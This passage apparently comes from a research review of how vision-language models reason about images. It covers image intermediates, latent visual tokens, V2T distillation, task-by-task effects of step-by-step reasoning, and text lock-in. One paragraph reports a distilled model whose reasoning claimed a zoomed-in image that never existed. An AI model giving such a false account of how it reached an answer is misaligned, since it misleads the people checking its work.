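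The high correlation for clarity has a different problem, which is that the clarity rating may partly measure accuracy. The top mark went to intermediates that fully expressed the visual logic associated with the question, and a rater who can see that a description leads to the right answer will probably find it clear. The paper also gives the scale inconsistently, as 0 to 3 in the main text and 1 to 3 in the instructions to raters.

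### One question inside LLaVA

In the same paper, Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation of how intermediates help. Their attention curves for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which come from a single ScienceQA question, show that without an intermediate, attention from the last token to the image dropped to almost nothing after layer 12 of 32. With an intermediate, attention to it stayed high in the later layers. They take this to mean that intermediates carry visual information deeper into the network than the image itself does.

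They also blocked connections inside the model. In the example shown, LLaVA wrongly chose A without an intermediate and correctly chose C with one. Blocking attention between the question and the intermediate before layer 19 largely prevented the correct choice, while blocking the flow from the image had no effect. This causal test shows that a model can answer from the intermediate alone, but the paper illustrates it with only one question and doesn't give the number of cases. Image-swap tests, covered in the section on wrong answers, are a better guide to how often this happens.

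### Problems that are hard to describe

The case for reasoning with pictures instead of text rests on problems that people solve by marking up or redrawing an image. *CoMT* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues) contains 3,853 such questions, with reference solutions that include pictures. Models had to count the people in a crowd, name a shape made of tangram pieces, count the differences between two similar images, or solve a geometry problem from a written description of its diagram.

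Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023, averaged 33.4% when it answered directly and 31.1% when it reasoned step by step. It averaged 30.2% when asked to imagine, in words, the state of the picture after each step, and 25.9% when asked for a description first. Guessing would give 25.5%. None of the other five models scored above 27% with any prompt.

Scores this close to chance are weak evidence about the choice between words and pictures. The geometry problems had no image to describe, and Gemini's accuracy on them fell from 28.9% to 18.0% when the prompt asked for a description. The comparison of prompts also didn't supply the reference pictures, so it shows that text failed, but not that pictures would have succeeded. *Visual Thoughts* later used three of the four CoMT tasks and got a different result for text. Prose raised GPT-4o's average on them from 27.7% to 32.2%, and edited images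 raised it to 37.5%. The weak baseline in *Visual Thoughts*, where the model was told to avoid descriptions, may explain part of the disagreement.

Zhou and colleagues did supply pictures in MIRA, the benchmark of sketching problems described in the first section. The 15 closed models they tested in 2025 averaged 13.3% when answering directly, the same with written reasoning, and 18.0% when given the drawings. Most of the gain came from physics problems, where the average rose from 20.6% to 40.0%. On abstract puzzles, it rose only from 9.5% to 10.5%.

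For closed models, the drawings added 4.7 points on average, while the text prompts that the team wrote to match them added 1.4. This gap isn't strong evidence for pictures, because the two conditions didn't contain the same information. For a billiards problem, the text prompt explains how to trace the ball by reflecting the table at each cushion, but it doesn't give the path. A fairer comparison would put the content of the drawing into words, such as by listing each cushion the ball hits.

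The supplement by Zhou and colleagues to the 2026 conference version adds newer models, and its results for single tasks show how much depends on the content of the drawings. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored as follows, in percent:

| Task | Direct | Written reasoning | Supplied drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which pocket a billiard ball enters | 23.8 | 9.5 | 100.0 |
| Number on top of a rolled die | 26.9 | 34.6 | 100.0 |
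| Which two shapes overlap most | 40.0 | 43.3 | 96.7 |
| Reading a clock in a mirror | 23.3 | 23.3 | 66.7 |
| Direction of the last gear | 25.0 | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| Result of folding a paper plane | 20.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Counting stacked cubes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Each of these tasks has only about 20 to 30 problems, so small differences mean little. The perfect scores probably arise because the drawing nearly contains the answer. If the drawing shows the ball's whole path, the model only has to read the number on the last pocket. With the cubes, the model still has to count, and the drawings didn't help at all.

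MIRA therefore shows that good models can use a good drawing. It doesn't test whether they can make one, because Zhou and colleagues judged that the models of the time couldn't reliably draw while reasoning. A system that makes its own drawings could make mistakes in them, as it does in written descriptions.

### Keeping the picture as vectors

A model can reason with vectors, called latent tokens, that stand for a picture instead of drawing one. In latent visual reasoning, the model takes its last hidden state directly as the next input instead of turning it into a word. It does this for a few steps, often 6 to 12, before it returns to writing words.

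Yang, Yu and colleagues used this approach in their 2025 system Mirage. They first trained the latent tokens to match the encoded vectors of helper images, then trained on the text alone, and finally used reinforcement learning. They report better multimodal reasoning on several benchmarks without generating any images. The first stage of such training usually minimises a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \gamma\, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell(\hat{z}_k, z_k^*),$$

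where $\hat{z}_k$ is one of the model's $K$ latent tokens, $z_k^*$ is the corresponding vector from the helper image, $\ell$ measures the distance between them, and $\gamma$ sets how much this distance counts.

A better score after this training doesn't prove that the model uses its latent tokens, since it has also learned from the accompanying text. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tested four other systems of this type by replacing the latent tokens with useless ones. Accuracy on the 191 questions of V\*Bench, in percent, was:

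| Latent tokens | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 63 | 80 | 72 | 82 |
| From part of an unrelated image | 61 | 81 | 71 | 79 |
| Random noise | 60 | 81 | 70 | 80 |
| Zeros | 65 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| None | 46 | 81 | 71 | 78 |

The team made such comparisons for six versions of the four systems on three benchmarks. In none of the 18 cases did the model's own latent tokens do significantly better than every replacement. This is a demanding criterion, and some replacements did hurt performance, such as removing ILVR's latent tokens. An earlier training stage of Monet also did worse with some replacements on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. Its accuracy fell from 70.2% to between 33% and 42% with noise, zeros or no latent tokens, but was 69.8% with latent tokens from an unrelated image. So a model can depend on having familiar tokens in those positions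 without using the information in them.

Viveiros and colleagues also found that when they replaced the latent tokens with zeros, the three systems they examined attended more to those positions while writing the answer. In LanteRn, the share of attention on them rose from 0.24% to 1.43%, although zeros contain no visual information. Attention weights are therefore poor evidence of where a model gets its answer, which is another reason for caution about the curves from LLaVA.

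Mirage was not among the four systems, but Viveiros and colleagues cite a separate 2026 study that found that its latent tokens also had limited causal influence. *Mull-Tokens* (2026) reports that a model trained to alternate between text and visual latent tokens did worse on a visual puzzle than one that reasoned in text.

The training data seem to be a large part of the problem. The helper images for most of these systems are crops of the original, so the latent tokens add no information to the image the model already has. To test this, Viveiros and colleagues retrained LanteRn with the relevant region of the original image covered up. The retrained model learned to use the latent tokens, scoring 75% with tokens from the true crop and 59–61% with useless ones.

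They then trained it on 4,000 problems with Tetris-like shapes. The model saw one shape before and after a rotation and had to choose the picture that showed a second shape after the same rotation. It scored 86% with latent tokens from the correct helper image, but 33% with latent tokens it produced itself. Guessing would score 25%, and a version trained with meaningless placeholders scored 34%. In the one example the paper prints in full, the helper image appears to be the second shape already rotated, which is the answer. As in MIRA, the model could use a picture that contained most of the solution but couldn't produce it.

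The latent tokens that the models produced were so alike that they could hardly represent different pictures. In the original LanteRn, tokens for different questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.97–0.98, compared with 0.60 for the true tokens.

### Training with pictures and answering in words

Yang, Naharas and colleagues keep pictures for training only. Their 2026 method V2T first trains a teacher, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on solutions in which pictures accompany the written steps. A student then learns to write the same steps from the original image alone. Its training loss is

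$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}.$$

The first term rewards the student for reproducing the written solution. The second brings its probabilities for each word closer to those the teacher computes with the pictures in view. The third applies when a picture is a crop or other transformation of the original image, and trains the student to attend to the corresponding part of the original.

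One argument for leaving out the pictures at the end is that they can interfere with the text. The team gave a model the first steps of a correct solution to an object-counting problem and let it finish. When given three steps, it was right 64% of the time with the pictures and 56% without them. When given seven, it was right 60% of the time with the pictures and 66% without them, perhaps because the written steps already contained most of what the pictures showed.

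The main results, in percent, compare V2T with the same base model trained in other ways:

| Training | Held-out puzzles | Broader benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Written steps only | not reported | 56.2 |
| Written steps with pictures (the teacher) | 61.2 | 54.9 |
| V2T without the attention term | not reported | 57.1 |
| V2T | 75.5 | 61.8 |

On puzzles like those in the training data, V2T scored 17.9 points higher than the untrained model and 14.3 points higher than its teacher. The teacher was at a disadvantage because it learned with pictures but had to answer without them. A model trained on the written steps alone would be a more informative comparison, but the paper reports that only for the broader benchmarks.

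On these benchmarks, learning from the teacher's word probabilities added only 0.9 points to the score from training on the written steps, which left the student slightly below the untrained model. The attention term added another 4.7 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning where to look in the original image, and there's little sign that the student learned to describe the extra pictures in words.

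Even this gain is uncertain. The reported result uses $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The three other combinations averaged 56.2%, 56.5% and 56.7%, all below the untrained model's 57.8%, and each setting had only one training run. V2T also didn't make the models much better at reading images. When GPT-4o sorted the errors by type, it counted 364 perception errors for V2T and 366 for the model trained on the written steps alone. But errors about spatial relations and the wider scene fell from 241 to 193.

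V2T takes little compute to run because it writes ordinary text. The team estimates that latent tokens double the compute needed for an answer, while generating pictures multiplies it by 30 and using image tools by 45. But the student model also learned from the teacher to refer to pictures. When asked about the colour of a distant traffic light, it correctly answered red but wrote that the zoomed-in image clearly showed the lights. There was no zoomed-in image, so the text would mislead anyone checking how the model reached its answer.

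## On which tasks does step-by-step reasoning help or hurt?

When VLMs reason in writing before they answer, they tend to do better at mathematics, science and comparing several images, and worse at counting objects, marking where something is and judging spatial relations. Most of these average effects are between 2 and 6 points, but reasoning helps much more on some visual puzzles.

The evidence comes from benchmarks that compare direct answering with chain-of-thought of any kind. Models often describe the image as they reason, but the prompts rarely require a description first, so the results are only indirect evidence about the effect of putting an image into words.

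### Twelve tasks with and without reasoning

The broadest comparison is *Look Light, Think Heavy*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026. It tested 14 VLMs from 2024 and 2025 that had no special training for reasoning, including Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Each model answered questions from 12 tasks, once directly and once after reasoning.

On average, reasoning raised accuracy by 6.1 points on mathematics, 4.9 on questions about several images and 2.9 on science. It lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on counting, 4.6 on visual grounding (giving the coordinates of a box around a described object) and 3.3 on questions that combine a photograph with general knowledge. On logic and algorithm puzzles, it often raised the accuracy of larger models and lowered that of smaller ones.

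One of the mathematics problems shows why writing can help. A diagram has four angles, labelled $x/6$, $x/4$, $x/3$ and $x/2$, that together make a straight line. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 168 when asked directly. When it reasoned, it wrote down the labels and solved

$$\frac{x}{6} + \frac{x}{4} + \frac{x}{3} + \frac{x}{2} = \frac{15x}{12} = 180^\circ,$$

which gives the correct answer, 144. Once the four labels are in the text, the rest is algebra.

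In a counting example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed seven objects in a picture that contained nine, then counted the list correctly. Reasoning can also lead a model away from a correct answer. GPT-4o had to find the missing number in a hexagon that showed 6, 4, 7, 1 and 9. It correctly chose 3 when asked directly. When it reasoned step by step, it tried several sums and averages, settled on 6, which was not an option, and then answered 8 without a clear reason.

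The gain on questions about several images is the most relevant to visual chain-of-thought. The researchers noticed that models tended to describe each image and then reason from the combined descriptions, although nobody had told them to.

These averages are less precise than they look. Most of the tasks have only 200 questions, so a drop of 4.8 points is about ten questions per model. Each model also answered each question only once, with some randomness.

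### Steps that need the image

To find out which steps models find difficult, the same team had o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write sub-questions for the mathematics and logic problems. Visual sub-questions require the image, such as deciding whether two shapes are similar, while textual ones require only what is already in words, such as solving an equation. Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual sub-questions, and their scores on the full problems tracked their visual scores more closely than their textual ones.

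This suggests that reading and interpreting the image is the harder part, but the gap could have other explanations. Nobody matched the two kinds of probe for difficulty, and solving an equation may be an easier step. The published prompt for checking textual probes also seems to contain a mistake, because it requires each probe to depend on the image. However, a manual check found that 93.0% of the mathematics probes and 88.5% of the logic probes were sound.

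The paper's title refers to how the chains change from start to end. The researchers divided each chain into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark the passages that rechecked the image's content and those that rechecked the reasoning. Checks of the reasoning became more common up to the middle of the chain and then less common. Attention to what the image showed declined steadily from the start.

Part of this decline, which *Look Light, Think Heavy* treats as a weakness, would be expected in any sensible chain. GPT-4.1 was told to count actively describing the image as visual reflection, even if the reasoning model wasn't correcting anything, so a model that first reads two bar heights and then adds them would show the same decline. A second test is better evidence of a weakness. When the team hid essential parts of the images behind mosaics, the reasoning models expressed more doubt of both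 kinds but often answered anyway.

### Spatial questions

Spatial questions ask, for instance, which of two objects is closer, or what a scene looks like from another side. Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, tested 17 models on 13 such benchmarks, all with multiple-choice answers, and later added four more GPT models. They also presented their work at ACL in 2026. Average accuracy over the 13 benchmarks, in percent, was:

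| Model | Without a prompt to reason | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.5 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.7 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.1 | 64.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 42.8 | 42.2 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 66.4 | 61.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 38.3 | 37.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 65.4 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| GPT-4o | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.4 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9 | 60.6 |
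| GPT-5-mini | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 69.0 |

The team reports an average drop of 3%. The plain average for the first seven models in the table is 2.5 points. Guessing would score 38.8%. InternVL3-8B did only slightly better than that, and LLaVA-1.6-7B did slightly worse. Reasoning made almost no difference for the GPT models.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse with reasoning on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. The largest loss was 7.7 points, on the 3D part of CV-Bench. However, on 3DSRBench, which also tests 3D relations, six of the nine models with detailed results did better with reasoning. So knowing that a task is spatial may not be enough to predict whether reasoning will help.

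The first column doesn't strictly show direct answering either, because its prompt left out the instruction to think first but didn't forbid reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and the GPT-5 models, which are trained to reason, may have done so in both conditions, and that alone could explain why their scores barely changed.

Eight of the 17 models were versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that other teams had trained to reason about images. Seven of them, including two trained specifically for spatial tasks, scored below the 62.7% that the original model achieved without reasoning. When the original model was also prompted to reason, it scored 59.7%, and six of the eight beat that. Training thus seems to have removed much of the harm from prompted reasoning but added little beyond that.

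Kancheti and colleagues also replaced the images with plain grey ones and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was now the correct answer to every question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76.4% of the time without a prompt to reason and 43.4% with one. The eight reasoning models chose it between 5.6% and 47.7% of the time. The output of one of them, ViGoRL, described a cave entrance at the bottom of the grey image, below some trees, and gave coordinates.

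The comparison within Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the most reliable of these. ViGoRL's standard prompt included an instruction to pick the most relevant option if the answer was unclear, and the prompt for one of the benchmarks included an instruction never to refuse. Unless the researchers changed these instructions for the test, some models gave an answer partly because their prompts required one.

### Visual puzzles that benefit from reasoning

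Results from another benchmark point the other way. Törtei, Dahou and colleagues (2025), in *VisRes Bench*, built about 19,000 four-choice puzzles from photographs. On level 1, the model has to find the patch that completes a picture or recognise a partly covered scene. Levels 2 and 3 use grids of three by three photographs with one missing. On level 2, a single rule governs the colour, number or orientation of the objects, and on level 3 several of these vary together. Accuracy in percent, with thinking switched off and on, was:

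| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B | 23.9 → 29.2 | 26.7 → 39.2 | 25.2 → 25.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.2 → 28.2 | 24.1 → 37.2 | 23.5 → 26.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 23.6 → 31.2 | 28.3 → 46.8 | 24.0 → 31.4 |

Guessing would score 25%, so these models could hardly do the puzzles without thinking. MiMo-VL gained nothing from thinking on level 3, although Törtei and colleagues conclude that thinking helped every model on every level.

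GPT-5 was tested only at low and high thinking settings, and it scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher at the high setting. The gain on level 1 may be a mistake. The level 1 score reported for the high setting, 32.61%, is the same as GPT-5's score on one of the seven level 1 tasks, and its level 1 average is 31.10% in another of the paper's tables, slightly below the 31.43% for the low setting.

The large gains on level 2 make sense if a model can turn each photograph into a few words and then look for the rule in the text. For GPT-5 with thinking, success depended heavily on which attribute it had to read. It solved 96% of the puzzles when every row shared a colour, 61% when every row shared the number of objects, and 22% when every row shared their orientation. In a separate test on single photographs, GPT-5 correctly named the colour 97.6% of the time, the number of objects 94.2%, and the orientation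 49.6%.

Small reading errors add up over a grid. If GPT-5 reads each number correctly 94.2% of the time and its errors are independent, it reads all eight visible numbers correctly about 62% of the time ($0.942^8$). A puzzle may not require all eight, so this figure is only a rough guide.

Replacing every photograph with a short, correct description, such as "3 blue globes", raised GPT-5's accuracy from 49.8% to 85.0% on level 2 and from 34.4% to 66.0% on level 3. These descriptions helped the model far more than extra time to think did.

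### More reasoning on everyday visual problems

*Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) introduces VisReason, a set of 1,505 questions drawn from websites and Chinese civil service exams. Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its average score by only 1.1 points. The gains came mainly on tasks that involve finding rules, drawing conclusions and combining clues. Step-by-step reasoning helped little with spotting differences between pictures, 3D problems and counting patterns, and sometimes lowered scores.

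The benchmark also shows what happens when a model that already reasons is allowed to reason for longer. GPT-5-mini's accuracy at three settings, in percent, was:

| Category | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting patterns | 15.2 | 32.6 | 37.0 |
| Combining clues | 45.1 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Board games | 30.4 | 36.3 | 42.2 |
| 3D problems | 30.8 | 28.5 | 26.9 |
| Sudoku | 15.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 |
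| Spotting differences | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Average of all ten categories | 28.1 | 31.8 | 33.2 |

The counting result is the opposite of the one in *Look Light, Think Heavy*. It apparently rests on only 46 questions, since the percentages match 7 correct answers out of 46 at the low setting and 17 at the high one. Still, it suggests that longer reasoning can help with counting if a model has learned to use it. The decline on Sudoku is harder to explain, because the puzzle is pure logic once the digits are in text, and GPT-5-mini solved all ten easy puzzles that the researchers used as a check.

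### Results by task

The table below shows how accuracy changed when models reasoned before answering. The rows aren't strictly comparable because the studies used different models and different ways of turning reasoning on.

| Task | Change in points | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.1 | *Look Light, Think Heavy* |
| Several images | +4.9 | *Look Light, Think Heavy* |
| Science | +2.9 | *Look Light, Think Heavy* |
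| Logic and algorithm puzzles | Often up for larger models, down for smaller ones | *Look Light, Think Heavy* |
| Photographs plus general knowledge | −3.3 | *Look Light, Think Heavy* |
| Drawing a box around an object | −4.6 | *Look Light, Think Heavy* |
| Counting objects | −4.8 | *Look Light, Think Heavy* |
| Spatial questions, open models | −4.5 to −0.6 | Kancheti and colleagues |
| Spatial questions, GPT models | −1.2 to +0.5 | Kancheti and colleagues |
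| Completing a picture, open models | +5.0 to +7.6 | Törtei and colleagues |
| Grid puzzles with one rule, open models | +12.5 to +18.5 | Törtei and colleagues |
| Grid puzzles with several rules, open models | −0.1 to +7.4 | Törtei and colleagues |
| Everyday visual problems, GPT-4o | +1.1 | *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* |

### Why the studies disagree

The results depend a good deal on the choice of tasks. On many mathematics and science benchmarks, a description can replace the image almost completely. In the VisReason paper, Qwen3-VL-32B lost less than 6.35% of its accuracy on MMMU, MMMU-Pro and MathVista when it was given captions instead of images, but it lost 48.12% on the VisReason benchmark. These must be relative losses, because the thinking version of that model scored only 22.1% on VisReason to begin with. The science questions in *Look Light, Think Heavy* came from MMMU,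 so they probably favoured reasoning in text. Some MMMU questions don't even need a caption, as the RACRO results showed.

Step-by-step reasoning may be more likely to help when a task breaks down into items that a model can name reliably. Models can usually do this with colours and printed labels, but often can't with orientations and exact positions. This fits most of the results, but not the losses on general knowledge, where the model usually only has to recognise something like a sport. Whether a task counts as perception or reasoning is a poor guide by itself, because reasoning helped with picture completion, which is a perception task.

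Prompting a model to reason is also different from training it to. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, the open reasoning models were only slightly better on average than the models they came from, perhaps because their training had concentrated on mathematics. But Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking beat the ordinary version by 24.7 points on algorithm puzzles. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) points to promising results from trained reasoning in image classification and object detection, but questions whether reasoning helps consistently.

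Newer and larger models may lose less from step-by-step reasoning, but the evidence is mixed. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking lost less on spatial questions than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but it was also trained differently. Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost 2.6 points, as much as the 3B version. Kancheti and colleagues suggest that GPT models lost so little because their chains are shorter. GPT-5-mini wrote about 350 characters per chain, compared with about 3,600 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Yet the Qwen model lost only 0.6 points, and OpenAI's models may do further reasoning that isn't in their visible text.

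The wording of a prompt can affect a model's score as much as the reasoning does. GThinker, one of the reasoning models in the spatial study, scored 62.5% with the prompt it was trained with and 59.6% with a simpler request to reason. Without a request to reason, it scored 39.4% because it often wrote only line breaks, so that drop has little to do with whether reasoning helps it see.

The form of the answer matters too. On VisReason, moving GPT-5-mini from the low to the high setting raised its accuracy by 9.7 points on open-ended questions but by only 1.6 on multiple-choice ones, and slightly lowered it on questions that asked for boxes. These questions also differ in content, so the format may not be the only cause. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, the prompts for drawing boxes also asked for an option letter, although there were no options. This could have confused the models more in one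 condition than in the other.

### What a change in accuracy can hide

Suppose that $b$ questions are correct only with reasoning and $c$ only without it, out of $N$ questions in total. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = \frac{b - c}{N}.$$

On 200 questions, a drop of 5 points could mean that reasoning spoiled ten answers and corrected none, or that it spoiled thirty and corrected twenty. In the second case, reasoning helps on many questions, and a system that used it only on those would score higher than one that always or never used it. The standard error, which measures how much the result might vary by chance, is roughly $\sqrt{b + c}/N$, where $b$ is the number of answers spoiled, $c$ the number corrected and $N$ the number of questions. This is 1.6 points in the first case and 3.5 in the second, so in the second case a drop of 5 points in a single model could easily be due to chance.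 Averaging over 14 models reduces this error less than averaging over 14 independent tests would, because the models all answered the same questions.

We also can't tell from the difference why an answer changed. InternVL3.5-38B lost 4.5 points on spatial questions, the most of any model in the table, and more than half of that loss came from two of the 13 benchmarks. On one of them, MMSI-Bench, reasoning lowered the model's accuracy from 30.6% to 12.7%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored about 25% there on blank images, so a model that had just misjudged the scenes should have done better than 12.7%. Many of the chains probably ended without a usable answer, which the scoring counted as wrong.

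A gain can also have several causes. The model may have read the image more accurately, or read it equally well but made better use of what it read, as with the composition failures on charts. It may also have ruled out implausible options without using the image. When accuracy falls, the model may have misread the image, or read it correctly and then written something else. Distinguishing these causes requires experiments that change only the text or only the image, as Zhang did for spatial errors.

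## How does a written description lead to a wrong answer?

Sometimes a model answers a question about a photograph correctly when asked directly, but gets it wrong after writing about the photograph first. One explanation is visual forgetting, in which the model uses the image less the more it writes. Another is bad transcription, in which the model writes something false about the image and then bases its answer on it.

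If wrong answers come from forgetting the image, the length of the text should matter, and showing the image again should help. If they come from transcription, the content of the text should matter, and one short false sentence could be enough to cause an error. The evidence clearly favours transcription for short chains of reasoning about spatial relations, but it is much less clear for long chains.

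### The case for forgetting

One way to test whether a model forgets an image is to remove the image partway through its reasoning. In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this with QVQ-72B-Preview, a 2024 Alibaba model that writes long chains of reasoning. After the model had solved mathematics problems from MathVista, they kept the first part of each chain, deleted the visual tokens and had the model finish from the text alone. They excluded the 30.9% of questions it could answer without the image. On the rest, accuracy was 43.1% with the image throughout and 40.9% when it was removed halfway, while removing it early lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

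Sun and colleagues conclude that the model relies too heavily on its own text in the second half of its reasoning. But a model that had correctly copied every length and angle from a diagram would give the same result, because it would no longer need the diagram. The experiment therefore shows that the model can usually complete the second half without the image, but not that this is a fault.

*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* looks for direct signs that reasoning can lower accuracy, using three 7B reasoning models from 2025. In a test called early decision, the researchers cut off a model's reasoning at a comma, full stop or line break, added a sentence saying time was up, and had the model answer. On four benchmarks, accuracy first rose with the amount of reasoning and then levelled off. On MMStar and HallusionBench, which depend heavily on visual detail, accuracy ended more than 2 points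 below its peak.

GPT-5 then sorted the errors of one of the models, Vision-R1, and attributed 55.2% to misreading the image and 33.1% to faulty logic. In more than half of the misreadings, the model had given the correct answer at an earlier cut.

This share probably overstates the harm, because one correct answer at any earlier cut was enough to count. Someone guessing at random four times among four options would be right at least once 68% of the time. Using only one fixed cut recovered 4.5% to 8.8% of the errors, depending on its position. These figures also don't count the correct answers that stopping early would have made wrong.

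The slides for *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* give an example with four white cats. The model answered 4 when it was stopped after describing two of them, but when it was allowed to continue, it described five cats and answered 5. In another example, it listed three profits from a chart and added them correctly, but the total was wrong. Both wrong answers match what the model had written, so transcription errors explain them at least as well as forgetting the image does.

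Other results in the paper do point to forgetting. Inserting a smaller copy of the image at four points in the chain raised accuracy by about 1.5 points, and reminders such as "I have to look back" helped a little less. The researchers also interrupted Qwen2.5-VL-7B at different points in its reasoning to ask whether a simple statement about the image was true. GPT-5 had written these statements without seeing the question, so Qwen's earlier reasoning seldom contained the answer. Qwen's accuracy fell as the reasoning went on, eventually approaching the 50% expected from guessing.

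A false sentence about one part of a picture can't easily explain why a model misjudges an unrelated part, so such mistakes are the paper's best evidence for forgetting. However, the interruption itself may confuse a model more when it is far into a solution. Repeating the test after unrelated text of the same length would show whether length alone causes them.

### Replacing the reasoning with filler

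Zhang ran a control of this kind in November 2026, using spatial questions with two possible answers. The models reasoned for up to 512 tokens after the words "Let's think step by step." Zhang then added the start of an answer and took the option letter to which the model assigned the higher probability. For direct answers, Zhang used the same procedure without the reasoning.

For the control, Zhang replaced the reasoning with neutral sentences about the history of paper, cut to the same number of tokens. In another condition, the model kept its own reasoning but saw the image again before answering. Accuracy on 2,850 questions, in percent, was:

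| Model | Direct | Reasoning | Filler | Reasoning, then image again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 80.3 | 71.5 | 79.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.9 | 82.1 | 86.6 | 82.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 89.6 | 84.5 | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.4 | 67.2 | 74.1 | 68.0 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 74.5 | 72.8 | 74.4 | not run |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 | 87.6 | 91.6 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 92.8 | 91.4 | 92.8 | not run |
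| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.3 | 85.8 | 84.0 | 85.9 |

With filler, every model stayed within 2.3 points of direct answering, and showing the image again recovered at most 0.8 points. The losses in the second column must therefore come mainly from what the models wrote.

This worked only when the filler and the answer were in separate turns. When both were in the same reply, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 9.3 points lower because the filler changed which option letter the model tended to choose. In studies that add meaningless text to a reply, this effect can easily look like forgetting.

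Much of the drop in performance with reasoning comes from 500 drawings of two shapes, which overlap in most of the drawings. Without these drawings, only three of the eight models did significantly worse with reasoning, and one did significantly better.

### The image-swap test

Showing the image again may fail because the model relies more on its text than on the image. To test this, Zhang kept the text and changed the image.

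Suppose a photograph shows a cup to the left of a plate, and the model writes that the cup is on the left. A researcher removes any concluding sentence that gives the answer, flips the photograph horizontally so that the cup is on the right, and asks for the answer again with the remaining text unchanged. A model that uses the image should now answer "right", while one that relies on its text will still answer "left".

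If $v$ is the original image, $v'$ the mirrored one and $g$ the correct answer for $v$, the image effect in points is

$$E = 100\,\bigl[P(\text{answer} = g \mid v) - P(\text{answer} = g \mid v')\bigr].$$

It is 100 if the answer always follows the image and 0 if the swap makes no difference.

On 151 photographs, the average effect for seven models was 69.6 points when they answered directly and 3.4 points when their own text was held fixed. In 125 cases, a model had written a false relation about the original photograph, and it never used that photograph to correct the error, a pattern called text lock-in.

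The swap shows that the image has almost no influence, even when it contradicts the text. Zhang doesn't treat following one's own reasoning as a fault in itself, and it is sensible as long as the reasoning is right.

The same thing happened with other images. In one set, Zhang pasted two overlapping objects onto a photograph, then reversed which one was in front. Zhang did the same with drawn shapes in another set.

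| Images | Model | Effect, direct | Effect, own text fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored photographs | Average of seven | 69.6 | 3.4 |
| Pasted objects | Average of seven | 20.5 | 3.0 |
| Drawn shapes | Molmo-7B-D | 76.5 | 8.9 |
| Drawn shapes | Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.3 | 8.4 |
| Drawn shapes | Qwen3-VL-32B | 92.8 | 0.1 |

The 0.1-point effect for Qwen3-VL-32B is too low because some of its text still contained clauses that stated a conclusion. Removing those clauses as well raised the effect to 24.2 points, which is still far below 92.8.

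Lock-in develops over a few sentences. On drawings that Qwen3-VL-8B got right both ways, the image effect was 47.1 points before the model had written any relation, 26.9 points just after it wrote the first true relation, and 7.8 points two sentences later.

Blocking attention inside the models gave a similar result. When seven models answered directly, blocking attention to the image changed 27–54% of their answers about overlapping shapes. When their own text was present, blocking attention to the image changed only 2–9% of answers, while blocking attention to the last written relation changed 10–24%.

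Lock-in is not inevitable, since three of the six closed models that Zhang tested noticed the swapped image and followed it.

### How false relations get written

Zhang divides the failure into three stages: the model writes down a relation, uses it in place of the image, and draws a conclusion from it. Errors can occur in the first or last stage.

The description goes wrong partly because writing it changes which visual cues a model uses. When two shapes overlap, the front one interrupts the outline of the other. This is a reliable sign of depth, but many models instead assume that whatever is lower in the picture is closer.

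Zhang made 1,600 questions about which shape was closer, in which neither height in the image nor size predicted the answer. When asked directly, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the lower shape 95.6% of the time and got 53.4% right, barely better than guessing. After reasoning in writing, it chose the lower shape 70.4% of the time and got 56.9% right. All 13 open models tested on these questions relied less on height when they reasoned in writing.

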